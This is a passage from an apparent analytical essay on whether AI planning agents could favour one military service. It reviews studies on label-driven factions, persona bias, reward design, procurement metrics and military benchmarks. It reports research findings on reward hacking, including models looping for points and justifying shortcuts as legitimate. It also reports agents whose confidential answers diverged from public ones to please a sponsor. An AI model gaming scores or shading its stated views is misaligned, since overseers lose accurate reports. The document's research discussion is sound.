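Chen's agents had no common task, so favouring their own group did not harm a shared mission. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave agents goals that they could reach only together. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents ran on models from three to five families, including Gemma and Qwen. In one game, they had to elect a leader with at least 75 per cent of the votes. In the other, they voted members out, each time by a majority of about two-thirds, until only a few remained. In every round, each agent voted and sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice.

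Some groups saw each agent's true model family. Others saw false ones, because the researchers had shuffled the labels, and the rest saw no labels at all. The researchers then measured how often a message was followed by agreement:

agreement rate = number of times the recipient's next vote matched the sender's ÷ number of messages the sender sent to that recipient

A group counted as factional only if it passed two kinds of test. Agents with the same label had to agree more often than agents with different labels, and the clusters in the pattern of agreement had to match the labels.

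All 24 experiments with visible labels, true or false, produced factions, and none of the 12 without labels did. Each experiment had 50 runs. On a scale from 0 (clusters unrelated to the labels) to 1 (an exact match), the groups without labels scored between 0.02 and 0.08. With true labels, the scores were 0.24 to 0.53 in the elections and 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game. When the labels were false, the factions matched them much more closely than they matched the models that actually wrote the messages. Colours such as teal and coral also produced factions, so the reputations of the model families can't explain the result.

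The labels made the groups slower and less successful. On average, labelled groups took 30 per cent more rounds to reach a decision and generated 55 per cent more tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They succeeded 81 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent for groups without labels. In the removal game, true labels reduced the chance of success by about a tenth in groups of nine and by almost two-fifths in groups of twelve. When groups elected a leader to answer a difficult science question for them, labelled groups were about 10 per cent less likely to get it right.

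These games come closer to parochialism than Chen's sharing task does, because the agents had a shared mission and the labels damaged it. But forming a faction isn't the same as giving advice that favours one's own unit, and no model family gained anything when one of its members became leader. The factions may not have reflected loyalty either. When an election has no right answer, the agents still have to agree on a candidate, and a visible label is an obvious basis for choosing one. Agents that rallied around their own label may have been using it as a way to settle the vote, even though it worked poorly.

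### Why the two results are compatible

The two studies seem to conflict, but they differ mainly in whether agents lost anything by taking sides. Chen found that a label alone had little effect once giving meant a loss for the giver, while Del Giudice and colleagues found factions wherever agents could see labels. Del Giudice and colleagues describe their games as "no-stakes" because no agent gained by supporting a member of its own family or lost by being voted out. An agent could therefore side with others who shared its label without losing anything, as in the version of Chen's task where labels had large effects.

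Factions in the voting games did make the whole group more likely to fail, but everyone shared that loss, whereas in one version of Chen's study an agent gave up its own points. The voting games also ran for as many as 20 or 30 rounds, so agents could learn how others with the same label voted and follow them, as we would expect from Chen's history effect.

Whether favoritism loses an agent points may not fully explain the difference in results, because the two studies also used different models and measured different things. Chen recorded how agents shared points, and Del Giudice and colleagues recorded whose votes agents followed. Researchers could test the explanation by repeating the voting games and deducting points each time an agent sided with its own label. If the explanation is right, the factions should weaken.

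A military adviser's position is more like the free version of Chen's task. A naval planner who recommends more ships is dividing the government's money, and an AI planner gives up nothing of its own whatever it recommends. Chen attributes the large label effect in the free version mostly to the task. The effect may well be a poor measure of loyalty, but it could still be the better guide to how an agent would divide someone else's budget.

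Unlike Chen's agents and Tajfel's schoolboys, an agent with a campaign to win has a reason to ignore group labels. The voting games suggest that a shared goal may not be enough to make agents do so, although the agents in those games had little evidence to consider besides each other's messages.

### Facts from one's own side

An adviser can also be parochial in whom it believes. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave agents personas, which are short invented descriptions of a person's age, job, interests and character. Each agent answered a question alone and then saw the answers of two others, one with a persona like its own and one with a very different persona. In the main test both answers were wrong. The researchers took the agents that had first answered correctly and calculated

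bias = share that switched to the similar agent's wrong answer − share that switched to the different agent's wrong answer

The bias was positive in all three models tested, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, and it grew as the gap between the two personas widened. When the researchers hid the personas but left the answers unchanged, the bias fell close to zero. In another version, where one of the two agents was right, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 improved much more when the correct answer came from the similar agent, and largely ignored it when it came from the different one.

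In a joint headquarters, that habit could lead a Navy agent to dismiss a correct warning from an Army agent. That dismissal would be parochial if the Navy agent discounted the warning because of its source and the plan then favoured the fleet. The experiment didn't test whether the accepted errors benefited anyone, and all three models are well behind current ones. Telling the agent to judge arguments on their merits also reduced the bias, and was the most effective of three remedies that Lei and colleagues tried on GPT-4o.

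Favouritism may also depend on whether an agent thinks the other side is human. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups. Each agent chose among 13 ways of sharing points between two recipients, where a gain for one meant a loss for the other. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of agents. The favouritism disappeared when the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, but it could return if the agents were unsure whether this was true.

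Wang and colleagues think that models learn group bias from human text, along with a rule of fairness towards people that applies only when the models believe people are present. The experiment shows the change in behaviour but not its cause. If they are right, an AI planning staff could look fairer in a trial with human officers than it would be when dealing with another service's agents. The agents in this experiment gave up nothing by favouring their own side, so the effect might be smaller if they had something to lose.

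### Agents with an office to represent

An office gives an agent duties and superiors as well as a group to belong to. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) paired agents in three invented settings to discuss a company promotion, support for a political bill, or when to submit an academic paper. The instructions described each agent's role but didn't tell it to persuade the other or reach agreement. In some versions, one agent also had a reason to please the other, such as a past favour or a future grant. At every turn, that agent gave a public answer and a confidential one that the other agent would not see.

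The agents' public and confidential answers took different sides in about 3 per cent of cases when the agents had no added reason to please, and in 40 per cent when they had one. With such a reason, the rate ranged across the ten models from 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the promotion case, one agent wrote confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still thought the evidence for promotion was insufficient. Other confidential answers mentioned career risk.

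None of these models had a career, so the risk came entirely from the roles they were playing. This possibility is missing from the argument that models lack the motives for parochialism. If a planning agent's instructions describe a colonel whose next post depends on an admiral, the agent may defer to the admiral much as a real colonel would. Developers can avoid this by leaving careers out of the description, but only if they know that including them affects the agent's behavior.

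The agents were responding to imaginary career incentives, and they moved towards a powerful colleague's view rather than their own unit's interests, so the results don't show parochialism without such incentives. When the added history supported the position their role already favoured, public and confidential answers differed in only 0.5 per cent of cases. The comparison shows only that what an agent writes can depend on who it expects to read it, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the confidential answers as the models' true beliefs.

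In an earlier simulation, agents held offices that look more like rival military services. In *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025), one agent represented an agricultural institution that wanted more meat production, and another represented an environmental institution that wanted larger protected areas. A higher institution divided a budget between them after hearing from both, two lobby groups, a legal adviser and a research office. A person who knew the field and watched one run said of the agents, "They argued for their own interests". The budget stayed close to an even split.

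In a second run, the same person played the research office and tried to give neutral technical advice, at one point recommending that agriculture get 70 per cent of the budget. The agent playing an environmental lobby group objected, and the higher institution gave agriculture 45 per cent. This resembles a dispute between military services in which a compromise among advocates replaces advice about what would work best.

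But Zeng and colleagues had written those interests into the roles, describing the two institutions as trying to persuade the higher one to put their own goal first. The agents followed their instructions, as did the team at US Space Command that planned from an assigned viewpoint. The observer's remark also comes from a single run that the researchers meant only as an illustration. The simulation does show that a few sentences about an office's purpose can give an organizational interest to an agent with no personal stake.

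### Agents as armed services

A limited search found no experiment that gave language-model agents the roles of rival armed services. In military simulations, they have usually played countries. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes earlier studies in which agents acted as nations in invented crises, refought the world wars or played the board game Diplomacy. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that such wargames often show that models are quick to escalate and differ widely from one another. These findings don't show whether an agent would favour its own service when the services had to plan together.

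Results from groups called Blue and Gold may not carry over to an army and a navy. A model's training data contains a great deal about both services, including accounts of how they compete for money. The word "Navy" could lead the model to suggest more uses for ships, or the model could respond as if it had been asked to argue the Navy's case. Either could produce a larger gap between the groups than an arbitrary label does. A real planning problem could also produce a smaller gap, because it would give the model reasons unrelated to the labels to prefer one plan.

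Points are also a poor substitute for budgets. Chen found that favouritism depended on what agents knew about each other's wealth. It was 6.7 points among GPT-4.1 mini agents that couldn't see each other's wealth and 4.0 among those that could. With GPT-4.1, members of the poorest group favoured their own side by 5.5 points and members of the richest by 1.2. An agent advising a service that had just lost money might therefore behave differently from one advising a well-funded service.

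Small changes in wording can make some of these effects disappear. When Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero. But on nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried. Each of these estimates comes from eight societies or fewer, and fifteen of the eighteen models came from one company.

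Researchers could run a matched comparison with armed services that adds the likely causes of parochialism one at a time. They would first change only the service that the model advised, then add records in which earlier staffs had backed their own services, and finally add a duty to represent the service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models advising the Navy gave ships a larger share of the budget than models advising the Army did, by 2 percentage points when the instructions only named the service, 9 points when the models also read the records, and 20 points when they also had a duty to represent the service. The name would account for 2 points of the gap, the records for another 7 and the duty for the remaining 11. Even the 2-point gap would be parochialism without a career if it recurred under several wordings and made the plan worse.

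## How a training objective can do the work of a career

In these experiments, researchers gave the agents their labels, records and duties only at deployment. An AI system can also acquire a preference for one unit earlier, when developers train it on a local objective or on documents whose writers favoured one service. Operators could then delete every mention of the Navy from its instructions and still get advice that favoured ships.

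Suppose a developer builds a planning agent for an air unit and scores its plans by how many missions the unit flies. Training makes the agent more likely to produce plans like the high-scoring ones. The unit flies more missions when it has more fuel, so training strengthens the agent's habit of claiming fuel. When commanders later ask the agent how to divide fuel between air and ground units, it recommends a large share for the air unit.

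This can happen without the developer intending it. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) warns that rewarding each agent only for its own results encourages greedy behaviour and doesn't always foster collaboration.

The step from training to advice is the least certain part of this route. If the training tasks included requests for fuel, the agent has practised claiming it. If the unit always received a fixed amount, the agent may have learned only to use fuel well, and might divide it fairly. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model, one on the air unit's results and the other on the ground unit's, then asking both, without naming a unit, to divide something neither had handled in training, such as spare parts. If each copy favoured the unit it had trained for, the local objective would have produced a general bias.

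### Reward without payment

It is easy to think of a training reward as a wage that the agent works to earn. In practice it is a number that tells a program how to change the agent. The method that Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used to train language models compares several attempts at the same task. In simplified form,

adjustment = score of this attempt − average score of the group

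A positive adjustment makes the agent more likely to repeat an action, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose an air agent claims 2, 3, 5 and 10 units of fuel in four attempts, and its unit scores 14, 17, 22 and 32. The average score is about 21, so the program makes the two smallest claims less likely, the claim for 5 slightly more likely and the claim for 10 much more likely. The agent doesn't have to want a high score or know that its unit is being scored.

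An agent trained to claim fuel would keep claiming it after the scoring ended, until someone retrained it, whereas the Colombian colonels stopped standing out once the government withdrew the rewards. Training is therefore more like a promotion board that fills senior posts with bomber enthusiasts than like an officer who praises bombers to get promoted. Like a career, it produces advice that favours the unit whose success earned the reward.

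Some people think trained agents do come to pursue reward itself. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an internet forum, notes that the writer Gwern has argued this for a broad range of training methods. The idea is more plausible for language models, because the text they learn from before this kind of training discusses rewards. The two views predict different behaviour when an agent learns that nobody will score its advice. An agent that pursued reward would no longer have a reason to claim extra fuel, whereas one with a trained habit would still claim it.

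One could defend the claim that military parochialism requires careers by counting numerical feedback as a kind of career. That description might suit an agent that expects a reward for its advice, but it fits poorly for an agent that expects nothing and simply repeats what training strengthened.

### When a unit's score conflicts with the mission

Two researchers at NASA worked out when it is safe to give each agent its own objective. Let G be the value of the whole mission (in the earlier formula for biased advice, the letter stood for the value an adviser places on its unit's growth). Let g_i be the local objective used to train agent i. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call a system "factored" if this holds for every agent:

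a change in agent i's action alone raises g_i if and only if it raises G

An agent in a factored system can't raise its own score by harming the mission. It can still lower another unit's score if the mission as a whole gains.

Defining G as the sum of the units' scores does not guarantee this. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of two routers, the devices that direct traffic in a computer network, each with one packet of data to send. Each router can use a private link that costs 2 or a shared link that costs x³ in total when x packets use it. The shared link costs only 1 for a single packet, so both routers choose it, and the total cost is 8. Using the two private links would have cost 4, and sending one packet over the shared link and the other over a private link would have cost 3. Each router made the choice that looked best for its own packet, even though the network's cost is the sum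 of theirs.

Fuel for two military units can work in the same way. Suppose a commander has ten units of fuel and gives a of them to the air unit and the rest to the ground unit. With invented numbers, the value to the mission is

G = 10√a + 14√(10 − a)

The first term is the air unit's result and the second is the ground unit's. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of fuel adds less than the one before. The air unit gains 10 points from its first unit of fuel but only 1.6 from its tenth.

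| Fuel for air (a) | Air unit's score | Ground unit's score | Mission value (G) | Air agent's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 42.0 | 52.0 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 34.3 | 54.3 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 22.4 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 | −12.6 |

An agent that has learned to maximise the air unit's score claims all ten units of fuel, which gives a mission value of 31.6. The best whole-number split gives the air unit three and yields a mission value of 54.4. Moving from three to ten adds 14.3 points to the air unit's score and takes 37.0 from the ground unit's, but the air agent's objective includes only the gain. An agent trained on the ground unit's score would make the opposite mistake and leave the air unit with no fuel. In a matched comparison, the two agents would disagree by ten units of fuel,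 the largest gap possible, even though they had the same facts and neither had a career.

The conflict arises because the units share the fuel. If each had a supply the other couldn't use, a plan that raised one unit's score would also raise G. Developers could therefore train an agent quite safely on one unit's results if the agent only scheduled repairs for that unit's own mechanics. The same agent might become a parochial adviser if commanders later asked it how many mechanics each unit should have.

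### The difference reward

The simplest way to satisfy Wolpert and Tumer's condition is to train every agent on G itself. But in a large force, each agent has only a small effect on G. If a better choice by one agent adds 2 points to G, while the choices of hundreds of others move it up or down by 50, the score is almost useless for judging whether that agent chose well. An agent that performs poorly can also receive a high reward because the rest of the team did well.

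Wolpert and Tumer propose subtracting what would have happened without the agent's contribution:

D_i = G − G₋ᵢ

Here D_i is the difference reward for agent i, and G₋ᵢ is the value of the mission with that agent's contribution set to zero. They named it the "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The agent's actions can't affect G₋ᵢ, so changing them alters D_i and G by the same amount. Subtracting G₋ᵢ also removes much of the noise from other agents, because their actions affect both G and G₋ᵢ.

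For the air agent, contributing nothing means claiming no fuel, which leaves all ten units to the ground unit and makes G₋ᵢ 44.3. The last column of the table shows G − G₋ᵢ, which is highest at a = 3. For the ground agent, the baseline is a = 10, and its difference reward is also highest at a = 3. The gap between the two agents' advice therefore shrinks from ten units to zero.

The designer can also use a baseline other than zero. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states that this kind of difference reward satisfies the condition whatever fixed contribution the designer subtracts. If the designer used a claim of five units as the air agent's baseline, every score in the last column would fall by 9.4, and a claim of three would still score highest.

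A careless designer could still bring the bias back. Suppose he removes the air unit from the calculation but leaves the ground unit with the 10 − a units of fuel it actually received. He then subtracts 14√(10 − a), which leaves 10√a, the air unit's local objective. The agent would again claim all the fuel, even though its score looked like a difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer avoid this by resetting everything the agent's action affects, which in this example includes the fuel left for the ground unit.

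In tests on simulated computer networks, routers that looked for the lowest-cost path for their own packets produced costs up to 32 per cent higher than routers that learned from an approximate difference reward. This was despite the first group having exact costs and the second only rough estimates. A network is much simpler than a war, but the result shows that the method can work without a perfect baseline.

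Researchers now apply related methods to language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a team of agents in which a planner assigns tasks to workers. The reward has three parts, based on whether the whole team succeeded, what each agent added to the result, and how well that agent used its tools.

### Evidence that agents follow the score

These calculations show what an agent would do if it learned its objective perfectly. Çağatan and Zhao studied what language models learn, using small text-based games in which the visible score differed from a hidden measure of the real goal. In one game, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a circuit. It scores points for entering marked squares in the right direction, but it can also collect points by moving back and forth over one square.

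The researchers trained four versions of the Qwen2.5 model on the visible score. After training, the two largest earned about 22 points on the visible score but ended near 0 on the hidden measure, where completing laps would have earned about 50. All four had done badly on both measures before training, so training produced the gap between the score and the goal.

The researchers estimated that completing laps would also have earned a visible score of about 50. The models had settled into the first habit that worked and missed a better way to earn points. This fits the view that reward shapes habits, but an agent that wanted points and hadn't discovered laps would have behaved the same way.

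Telling a model the real goal helped only partly. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a much larger model that the researchers hadn't trained on the game, improved from −9 to 22 on the hidden measure when they told it to complete laps. A version of the same model that reasons at length before acting scored 48 without being told. An instruction to serve the whole force might therefore weaken a planning agent's bias without removing it. But the researchers didn't try the lap instruction on the models they had trained, which are small by current standards.

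Larger systems also sometimes pursue a high score instead of doing the task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models and found rates of this behaviour from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's design and early training, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. R1-Zero's later training relied on rewards, while V3's relied mainly on examples. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that rewards caused the gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining figures like these into a single rate, because they depend on the tasks and the set-up. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, reports a similar pattern in leading coding models on hard problems and calls it a "learned shortcut".

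In 72 per cent of the shortcut cases that Thaman identified, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, and models often presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. A planning agent with a trained bias might also give respectable military reasons for its advice, so reading those reasons could be a poor way to detect the bias.

A model that exploits a faulty test gets a high score without doing the work, whereas an air agent that claims too much fuel improves its own unit's results but harms a unit that its score leaves out. The experiments therefore support the general claim that training can make agents pursue a high score even when that no longer serves the score's purpose, but they don't show how often a local objective would produce parochial advice.

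### The AlphaDogfight trials

An older military contest shows how designers can use rewards to produce different kinds of specialist. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a competition between programs that flew simulated F-16s. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, defeated seven other companies' agents and then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the agent flew straight at its opponents and sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force and Navy training rules normally forbid pilots to come within 500 feet of each other.

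The simulator's own reward counted only damage to the opponent. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the formula for an aircraft with its opponent in a narrow cone ahead of its nose:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

The damage formula applied between 500 and 3,000 feet, and under it an aircraft did two and a half times as much damage per second at 500 feet as at 2,000. The reward included nothing for keeping a safe distance, and a pilot who cared about getting home would have had reason to fly differently. Heron may have trained its agent with additional rewards, so the formula doesn't fully explain the agent's tactics.

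The second-place agent, built by Pope and colleagues, contained three separately trained pilot programs. They had the same inputs and basic design but different reward functions, and each learned to fly well in different parts of a fight. Designers could similarly train an air planner and a ground planner from one model, and neither would need to belong to a military service.

A fourth program, trained on the overall reward, decided which of the three should fly at each moment. Another remedy for local objectives may therefore be to let specialists keep them and train only the commander on G. But the fourth program could observe the fight directly and made its choice without recommendations from the specialists. A joint commander that relied on specialists for information about the war would have to correct for their bias.

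### Preferences learned from a service's papers

An agent could also become parochial without anyone scoring it on a unit's results. Developers train a language model first to predict text, and a model that predicts a navy's staff papers well will tend to reproduce the preferences in them. Suppose 100 papers on similar problems end with a recommendation, and 80 of them favour ships. If the model gives ships a probability p, its training score for those endings is

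80 × log p + 20 × log(1 − p)

The score is highest when p is 0.8, so training moves the model towards recommending ships 80 per cent of the time. This happens even if ships were the best choice in only half the cases, because the score measures how well the model predicts what officers wrote, whether or not they were right. Real models are trained on far more than 100 papers and then receive further training, so they won't reproduce the proportion exactly.

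An AI system can therefore acquire a service's identity and culture from text, without serving in it. American naval writing from the early twentieth century includes a good deal of Mahan, and a model trained on it could overvalue the fleet because it had absorbed his ideas, as naval officers may have done.

As with agents that imitate old planning files, the bias may originally come from the officers' ambition. This route is therefore weaker evidence against the necessity claim than the fuel example, where the bias comes from how the designer divided up the score.

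A model trained on naval papers would also learn real facts about ships. To separate knowledge from preference, researchers could train one copy of a model on Army papers and another on Navy papers, then give both a file with all the facts relevant to a new problem. If the copies differed only in what they knew, most of the difference in their advice should disappear. If the difference remained, and following either copy's advice made the plan worse, the copies would have learned a preference from the papers.

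Crisis simulations offer limited evidence that training gives models shared preferences. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four exercises, with the same briefings and choices as groups of students. Participants represented countries or organisations in crises over the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. Whatever their role, all six models tended to justify their choices in terms of stability, coordination and lower risk, and seldom reasoned as adversaries.

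The models also agreed with one another slightly more than with the students. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the six models scored 0.41, which fell to 0.39 when the researchers added the students' choices. Solopova and colleagues suggest that shared training could explain this, but the difference is tiny and they didn't change the training data to test this. In the three exercises with a second round, the models matched the students' choices less often in the second round than in the first, and also agreed less with each other.

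If ordinary text gives models a cooperative outlook, it might offset some of the rivalry in military papers. The roles in the wildfire exercise included two US agencies, FEMA, which handles disaster relief, and NOAA, which studies weather and oceans. The researchers compared the models' choices with the students' but didn't measure whether a model sought more money or authority for the agency it represented. Cooperative language wouldn't rule that out, since a naval planner can call for coordination and still ask for most of the budget.

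### Rewriting the objective

The best reply is that developers can change an AI system's objective much faster than a government can change an officer corps. Bash still found parochialism among future US commanders twelve years after the Goldwater-Nichols Act. A developer who discovers that an air agent claims too much fuel can replace its score, retrain it and install the new version in every headquarters. The developer doesn't have to wait for senior believers in the old doctrine to retire.

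*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) makes a similar point about economic regulation. A government that passes antitrust laws can only add penalties and rewards for people who already have their own goals. Designers of artificial agents face no such "organic" goals and can shape the agents' entire "psychology". This applies to agents that learn only from the designer's rewards. A language model starts with habits learned from its training text, so its developers have less freedom, though still much more than a promotion board.

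Changing how developers measure success can help a good deal. Thaman found that simple changes to the test environment reduced the rate at which models exploited it by 5.7 percentage points, or almost 88 per cent, without making them worse at the tasks. Çağatan and Zhao encouraged their models to explore, showed them more of their past moves and gave more precise credit for each step, but the bad habits remained. Those remedies all left the faulty score in place, so their failure doesn't show that a better score would have failed.

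A better score requires knowing G, which armed forces seldom observe. Air units can count their missions every day, and transport units can weigh what they deliver, but a force may go decades without fighting the kind of war it plans for. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* points out that AI needs plenty of data and many chances to train, while war is rare and unpredictable. Designers may therefore choose local objectives because they can measure them. Even if designers avoided local objectives in training, anyone who chose among the finished models by a unit's results could bring the bias back.

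Simulated wars can provide as many training runs as a designer wants, but someone has to decide what counts as success. The AlphaDogfight simulator could score every moment of a fight because its designers had already fixed the value of a hit at each distance. A campaign simulator needs similar values for air strikes and ground advances, and the services have reason to disagree about them. Army and Navy planners in the 1930s couldn't agree even on the aim of War Plan Orange, so a designer who needed a value for G would have had to choose between the two services.

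In the fuel example, suppose the air staff believes that the ground unit's term should be 8√(10 − a) instead of 14√(10 − a). An air agent trained with a difference reward based on that belief would claim six units of fuel, while a ground agent trained with the original formula would still give the air unit three. The two services would be arguing again, this time over whether the number should be 8 or 14, and peacetime exercises might not settle the question. The difference reward would still limit the harm. If 14 is correct, giving the air unit six units of fuel lowers the mission score by only 1.9 points, compared with 22.7 when the air agent claims all ten.

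## Evaluation metrics, procurement and developers' interests

Even if a developer trains a planning system on the value of the whole mission, an armed force can still end up with parochial advice because of how it chooses among the finished systems. Suppose a Navy office wants an AI planner for naval headquarters. It picks an evaluation metric, tests the candidates on a set of planning problems and buys the system with the highest score. The developer hopes to win the next contract too, so it adjusts the next version to score higher on the same metric. If the metric favours plans with many ships, both the purchase and the adjustments push the advice towards ships.

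Procurement alone can introduce a parochial bias. Suppose eleven versions of one model differ by chance in the share of a budget they would give to ships, from 45 to 55 per cent in steps of one point. The average is 50 per cent, which is also the best share for the mission. A buyer whose metric rises with the number of ships will choose the version that recommends 55 per cent. A promotion board that keeps advancing bomber enthusiasts produces a similar selection effect.

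| | Promotion board | Choosing an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Officers of one service | Systems from rival companies, or versions of one system |
| Basis for the choice | Superiors' reports and the board's own judgement | Test scores, often with speed, price and contract terms |
| Who can try to please the judges | The officers | The developer, while the model need not know or care |
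| What the winner fills | One post | Any number of posts, because operators can copy it |
| How to undo a bad choice | Wait for other officers to rise | Buy or train another system |

Copying a system selects more completely than promotion does. In the earlier example, one in ten senior officers still didn't favour bombers after two rounds of promotion. A force that installs the same system in every headquarters has no such minority.

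The Pentagon plans to make such choices often. In a January memo, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He also told the department's AI office to measure how much people use its AI systems and how the systems affect missions. The department will rely mainly on those figures to decide which projects to give more money and which to drop.

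Usage is a risky way to evaluate an AI adviser. If naval planners like an assistant that agrees with them, they will use it more and its budget will grow. Measuring how well the assistant serves the mission could correct this, but log-ins are much easier to count.

### A metric that reverses the ranking

An invented case shows how little a service has to distort a metric to change the result. Two planning systems, A and B, each plan the same campaign in a simulator, which gives separate marks out of 100 for the air and ground results. The buyer combines them:

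score = w × air result + (1 − w) × ground result

The weight w represents the importance of the air result. The Air Force sets it at 0.7 and a joint staff sets it at 0.4.

| | Air result | Ground result | Air Force metric (w = 0.7) | Joint metric (w = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 50 | 78.0 | 66.0 |
| System B | 60 | 75 | 64.5 | 69.0 |

The Air Force buys A, and the joint staff would have bought B. A scores higher whenever the weight on air, w, is above about 0.45. Even with air and ground weighted equally, which looks fair, A would score 70 points to B's 67.5.

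Tuning then widens the gap. Suppose each update can add either three points to a system's air result or five to its ground result. Under the Air Force metric, the air improvement is worth 2.1 points and the ground improvement 1.5, so A's developer works on air. After three updates, A scores 84.3 on the Air Force metric and 69.6 on the joint one. If the joint staff had bought B, B's developer would have worked on ground, and B would now score 78 on the joint metric. Buying A instead of B originally lowered the joint score by 3 points, and the difference is now 8.4. The Air Force has no obvious reason to think anything is wrong, because A's score on its own metric has risen with every update.

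Relabelling system A wouldn't expose the problem, because A might give the same air-heavy advice to either service. Researchers would have to compare A with the system the Army chose.

In this example, the joint weight of 0.4 is correct only by assumption. Commercial buyers can often set such weights by monetary value. In *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan point out that a programming test can put a price on each solved problem, whereas a military plan has to balance several kinds of success and risk.

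Testing a plan also requires assumptions about the enemy. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* discusses the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. Parnas argued that the software's designers would have to guess the characteristics of enemy weapons and could never test the system realistically before a war. A service that writes its own test can make such guesses in its own favour, perhaps without noticing. An air staff might assume weak enemy air defences because it has spent years planning to destroy them.

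### What existing benchmarks reward

A benchmark is a shared set of test problems with a scoring method. The best-known one for foreign-policy judgement is the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from CSIS and the military contractor Scale AI. It tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation between states, and alliances. Scale's team of postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students wrote and reviewed the scenarios. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void and must either accept its neighbour's refusal to renegotiate or send troops into the disputed area. Jensen and colleagues produced 66,473 questions by putting different countries into the same scenarios.

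In escalation scenarios with two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 per cent of the time and a small Llama 3.1 model about 45 per cent, according to CSIS's guide to the results, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

Changing only the country is close to a matched comparison, but a difference between countries isn't necessarily a bias. Britain and China have different allies and forces, so advice that is good for one may be bad for the other. The benchmark also can't detect favouritism towards an armed service, because it treats each state as a single actor. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this combines a state's bureaucracies into one.

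They also say that their questions have no objectively correct answers. Their benchmark describes a model's tendencies and rewards none of them until a buyer uses it to choose a model. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends that defence agencies use the benchmark to evaluate models before deployment. An agency that does so must then decide whether it prefers an adviser that recommends force 17 or 45 per cent of the time, and a service that gains from a bolder policy may prefer the higher rate.

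Benchmarks from 2026 reward particular answers. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) gave 21 commercial models 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, and found serious gaps. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945, and the closed models did consistently better than the openly released ones. A system could do well on both benchmarks and still give the Navy too much money, because obeying the law and choosing good tactics don't settle how to divide a budget.

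*SALUTE* (2026) comes closer to the problem because some of its questions test knowledge of military doctrine. One question is why a unit would delay setting up survey points, which fix positions on the ground, while GPS is working. Questions like that have a sound technical answer, but a test based on doctrine rewards agreement with what an armed force already believes. If doctrine overvalues one branch, the highest-scoring model may be the one that has learned the mistake best, and a buyer who chooses a model by its score will preserve the mistake.

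Salute-LLM, a model built by the same team as the benchmark, beat two versions of Qwen3-8B on all eight tasks. A developer that writes its own test can favour its own product. The result doesn't show that this happened, because a model adapted to military subjects should beat a general one of similar size on military questions.

Tests of nuclear decision-making also put models in the role of states. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models led opposing countries through simulated crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them. It also cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, can change a model's decision, so the benchmark repeats its questions and shuffles the answers. A buyer who tested each candidate only once could choose a model largely by chance.

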